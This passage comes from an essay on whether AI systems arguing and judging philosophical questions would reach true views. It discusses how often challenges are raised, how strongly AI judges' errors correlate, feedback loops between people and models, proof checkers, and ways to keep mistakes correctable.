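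|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 27% |
| 50% | 75% | 53% |
| 90% | 96% | 91% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.1% |

With judges who choose at random, the share falls from 75 to 53 percent. Selection produced most of the improvement when challenges took more resources, but now it produces almost none. The positions also become much less stable, with 42 percent changing each period instead of 7.5 percent.

Making challenges easy to raise still helps at first. If every position starts out bad and judges choose at random, 45 percent are good after one period of constant rearguing, compared with 15 percent when challenges are rare. The slower system doesn't overtake the faster one until the sixth period. A field with many neglected errors could therefore gain a good deal from a burst of criticism, provided the criticism slows down afterward.

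Making challenges easier also helps where selection favored the false view. In the earlier example about fish, the view that fish suffer had majority support only 20 percent of the time, because the fishing industry could reopen the question more easily than the fish's advocates could. If AI raised the advocates' chance of reopening it to 80 percent per period and the industry's to 90 percent, the view would have majority support 47 percent of the time. If four out of five challenges ended with the true view, the same change in reopening chances would raise that share from 50 percent to 78 percent.

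Somebody still has to want to make the challenge, and the fish can't make it themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that developers might design digital minds that never complain, however badly people treat them. AI can make it easier to speak for such beings, but people still need a reason to do it.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

If AI systems reargue nearly everything, the result depends mostly on who decides which arguments are better. People couldn't read that many arguments, so other AI systems would probably do much of the judging. One could average the verdicts of many systems, much as Cardozo hoped that judges' eccentricities would balance one another. Averaging helps only to the extent that the systems make different mistakes.

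Suppose that several judges score the same arguments and that their errors are equally large on average. Let c be the correlation between any two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. When n judges average their scores, the share of a single judge's squared error that remains is

c + (1 − c)/n.

Adding judges reduces only the part of the error that they don't share. If the correlation c between their errors is 0.6, a hundred judges still leave about 60 percent of a single judge's error, which is worse than the 50 percent left by two judges with unrelated errors.

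| Correlation between judges' errors (c) | Error left with 3 judges | Error left with 10 judges | Error left with 100 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 28% | 21% |
| 0.6 | 73% | 64% | 60% |
| 0.77 | 85% | 79% | 77% |

The last row uses a measured value. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasts of three models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and it was about the same on the 414 questions left after excluding those whose answers the models might have seen in training. For human forecasters, the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3.

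Those numbers may overstate the gap between models and people. If an event has a 60 percent chance and then happens, every forecaster who correctly said 60 percent is wrong by the same amount in the same direction. Some correlation is therefore unavoidable, and the amount depends on the questions. The range for humans comes from earlier research that didn't use the same 568 questions.

A larger comparison avoids this problem by using multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. In one collection of 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models did so 60 percent of the time, when random choice among the wrong answers would give 33 percent. In another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42 percent of the time, when random choice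 would give 13 percent.

Using models from different companies did very little to reduce shared mistakes. Other things equal, two models from the same company agreed on their mistakes only about 2 to 7 percentage points more often than two from different companies. The more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. As models improve, they may therefore share a larger proportion of their remaining mistakes.

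Some of this agreement has ordinary causes. People also choose tempting wrong answers, and Kim and colleagues don't report how often two people would choose the same one. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will also appear to share a mistake. But a test of Colombian law suggests that shared mistakes make majority votes much less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Weak models in the group may account for part of the difference. Still, 15 models with unrelated errors would reach 95 percent by majority vote even if each was right only 70 percent of the time.

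These results weaken the idea that agreement between models is evidence of truth. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each of ten models is right 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent and all ten agree, they are almost certainly right. Now suppose that on 60 percent of questions something in their shared training makes them all right or all wrong, and that they err independently on the rest. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.6, and when all ten agree they are right only about 71 percent of the time, barely more often than a single model.

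Shared mistakes are also a problem for the plan in which each generation of AI philosophers grades the next. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers without an answer key. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked answers correct when they contained mistakes it shared. It underrated models more accurate than itself because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were mistaken. Every step of the plan requires a grader to recognize a better philosopher than itself. Bentham's Bulldog proposes grading the quality of reasoning instead of the conclusion, which might help, though a grader that is confident in a wrong conclusion may easily find fault with a good argument against that conclusion.

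All of these experiments compare models' answers with known outcomes or an answer key. Disputed questions in philosophy have neither, so an experimenter can measure how often models agree about free will but not how often they make the same mistake.

### Opinions that come back as evidence

Models also learn from the people who use them, and those people learn from the models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could entrench false beliefs. In the paper's mathematical model, one AI system and a group of people estimate an unknown number. Everyone keeps taking measurements with random errors. The AI also learns from the people's estimates, and the people learn from the AI's.

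People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence twice and become too confident. The AI then learns from their estimates and spreads their overconfidence to everyone else.

Let N be the number of participants including the AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives each person's evidence compared with its own, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. Each time evidence travels from the people to the AI and back, its weight is multiplied by

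(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

With 100 people and both weights at 0.08, this number is 0.64, so every echo is weaker than the last and everyone's estimate eventually reaches the truth. With both weights at 0.12, the number is 1.44, and after ten round trips a piece of evidence counts about 38 times as much as it should. New measurements can't outweigh the old ones, because they start at their normal weight while the weight of the old ones keeps growing. The evidence from the first five round trips keeps about 84 percent of the total weight, however long people go on measuring. Qiu and colleagues prove that the threshold is exactly 1, and that above it the group's estimates never reach the truth.

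Unlike the courts in a cascade, everyone here uses their own evidence and keeps collecting more, but the early evidence drowns it out.

The result is less alarming than it sounds, because any estimate that isn't exactly right counts as false. The average of a hundred people's first measurements may be very close to the truth, and getting stuck there would do little harm. Getting stuck would do more harm if the early measurements all erred in the same direction and better ones came later. The weights may also fall as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues note that a poll of five million people can influence a reader less than a talk with five friends.

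They also ran a simulation in which a language model played 100 people with opinions on four topics from an online debating forum, such as whether a declining population is good for the young. The same model played an authority that read everyone's opinions and sent back a summary. On one topic, the opinions began in two camps and ended in a narrow cluster after 200 rounds. The simulation shows that this feedback loop can narrow opinions, but it doesn't show that real people would behave the same way, because the simulated people were told how far to trust the authority and all ran on one model.

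Their evidence from real people comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. The variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new versions and stayed lower, though in other cases it rose. The drops may have occurred because the new versions attracted different users or tasks, and using a narrower range of concepts does not mean holding false beliefs. The finding is consistent with a feedback loop but falls well short of showing that one has locked in an error.

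Qiu and colleagues expect fact-checking, and AI abilities that don't come from imitating people, to work against lock-in. But philosophers can't do much fact-checking on whether free will is compatible with determinism. If they ask models which view is strongest and publish papers that rely on the answer, and developers train the next models on those papers, a view could gain support every few years without anyone offering a new argument for it.

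### What a proof checker changes

If someone writes a mathematical proof in a suitable formal language, a computer can check every step, a protection that philosophers lack. In the formula, the chance that a challenge ends correctly then rises to nearly 100 percent. As the last row of the table on challenges shows, about 99 percent of positions are then good in the long run, even when people reargue almost everything.

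A proof checker also makes shared mistakes much less harmful. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but the majority vote couldn't identify which one. (If each question had four options, 15 random guessers would include a right answer about as often, so the figure is weak evidence of the models' ability.) With a proof checker, one correct model is enough, because the checker will reject the other 14 proofs even if they all make the same mistake.

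Philosophers can use a checker too, but only to test whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Chalmers observed that their opponents usually respond by denying a premise. Philosophers also can't use a checker to test whether a formal definition of knowledge captures what people mean by the word.

AI systems seem to improve fastest where such checks exist. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, AI agents attempted open-ended research on AI, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. These results are early, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve. But experiments eventually expose many bad ideas in AI research, so philosophy may be harder still.

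Carlsmith gives a reason to expect that. Nobody can check a forecast about 2040 today, but forecasters can practice on next month's events and learn which methods work. Philosophers have nothing similar to practice on, especially in ethics. They can find out whether other people come to agree with them, but that doesn't show they are right.

Shulman's plan is meant to make up for philosophy's lack of feedback by using feedback from other fields. It should at least eliminate systems that reason badly about everything. But two systems that differ only in how far they trust moral intuitions would probably get the same score in physics, so the test would give no reason to prefer either. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the right way to reason about unverifiable questions may differ from what works elsewhere. The plan might therefore remove the worst systems and leave several tolerable ones, as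 in Roe's account of law.

### Keeping mistakes correctable

If AI systems can't be relied on to find the right answer, people can still try to keep wrong answers from becoming permanent, for instance by maintaining separate lines of inquiry. Zollman's simulations support this when questions are hard and researchers are few, although Rosenstock and colleagues found that the benefit often disappears otherwise. The model of feedback between people and AI supports separation more strongly, because cutting trust or contact enough to bring (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ below 1 removes the lock-in. Developers could, for example, keep a body of philosophy that people wrote without AI help and train some systems only on that. So far the support for separation comes from mathematics and simulations.

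Researchers have tested varied models more directly, with the discouraging results described above. Systems with deliberately different rules of reasoning, as Shulman proposes, might differ more from one another, but this is still only a proposal. An inexpensive test would be to give such systems the multiple-choice questions that Kim and colleagues used and count how often they choose the same wrong answer.

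People can also keep conclusions open to revision. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued against aiming for one specific utopia, because locking in today's best guesses could permanently entrench errors that nobody can yet see. But in Cooter and Kornhauser's model, a position that is easy to reopen is also easy to lose when it is right. A reasonable compromise is to let people act on a conclusion in ways they can reverse and to require much stronger support before an irreversible step. Mansfield made a similar distinction when he left errors about property alone but corrected errors in court practice. This compromise is untested as a rule for AI systems.

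Keeping records of rejected arguments is probably the easiest safeguard against locking in early errors. The dissent in *Bard* was still available when the court reconsidered the rule. A good record includes both the argument and the reason for rejecting it. Such a record for the bacterial explanation of ulcers would have shown how much the rejection depended on the stain that Palmer used. AI systems could keep these records for everything they reject and recheck an argument whenever the reason for rejecting it fails. The law offers some evidence that this works, but a record won't help much if the system rereading it has the same blind spot as the system that wrote it.

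Carlsmith suggests giving AI systems the chance to reflect on their own views, under safe conditions, and studying where they end up. Such experiments could test for path dependence by giving many copies of a system the same arguments in different orders, much as the 2020 survey did with its trolley questions, and checking whether the copies reach the same conclusion. If they don't, the order of the arguments is determining the answer, but even copies that agree may share a mistake. To measure how well a group of systems recovers from a mistake, an experimenter could plant a known error early in a long inquiry, on a question with a checkable answer, and count the rounds until the group discards it.
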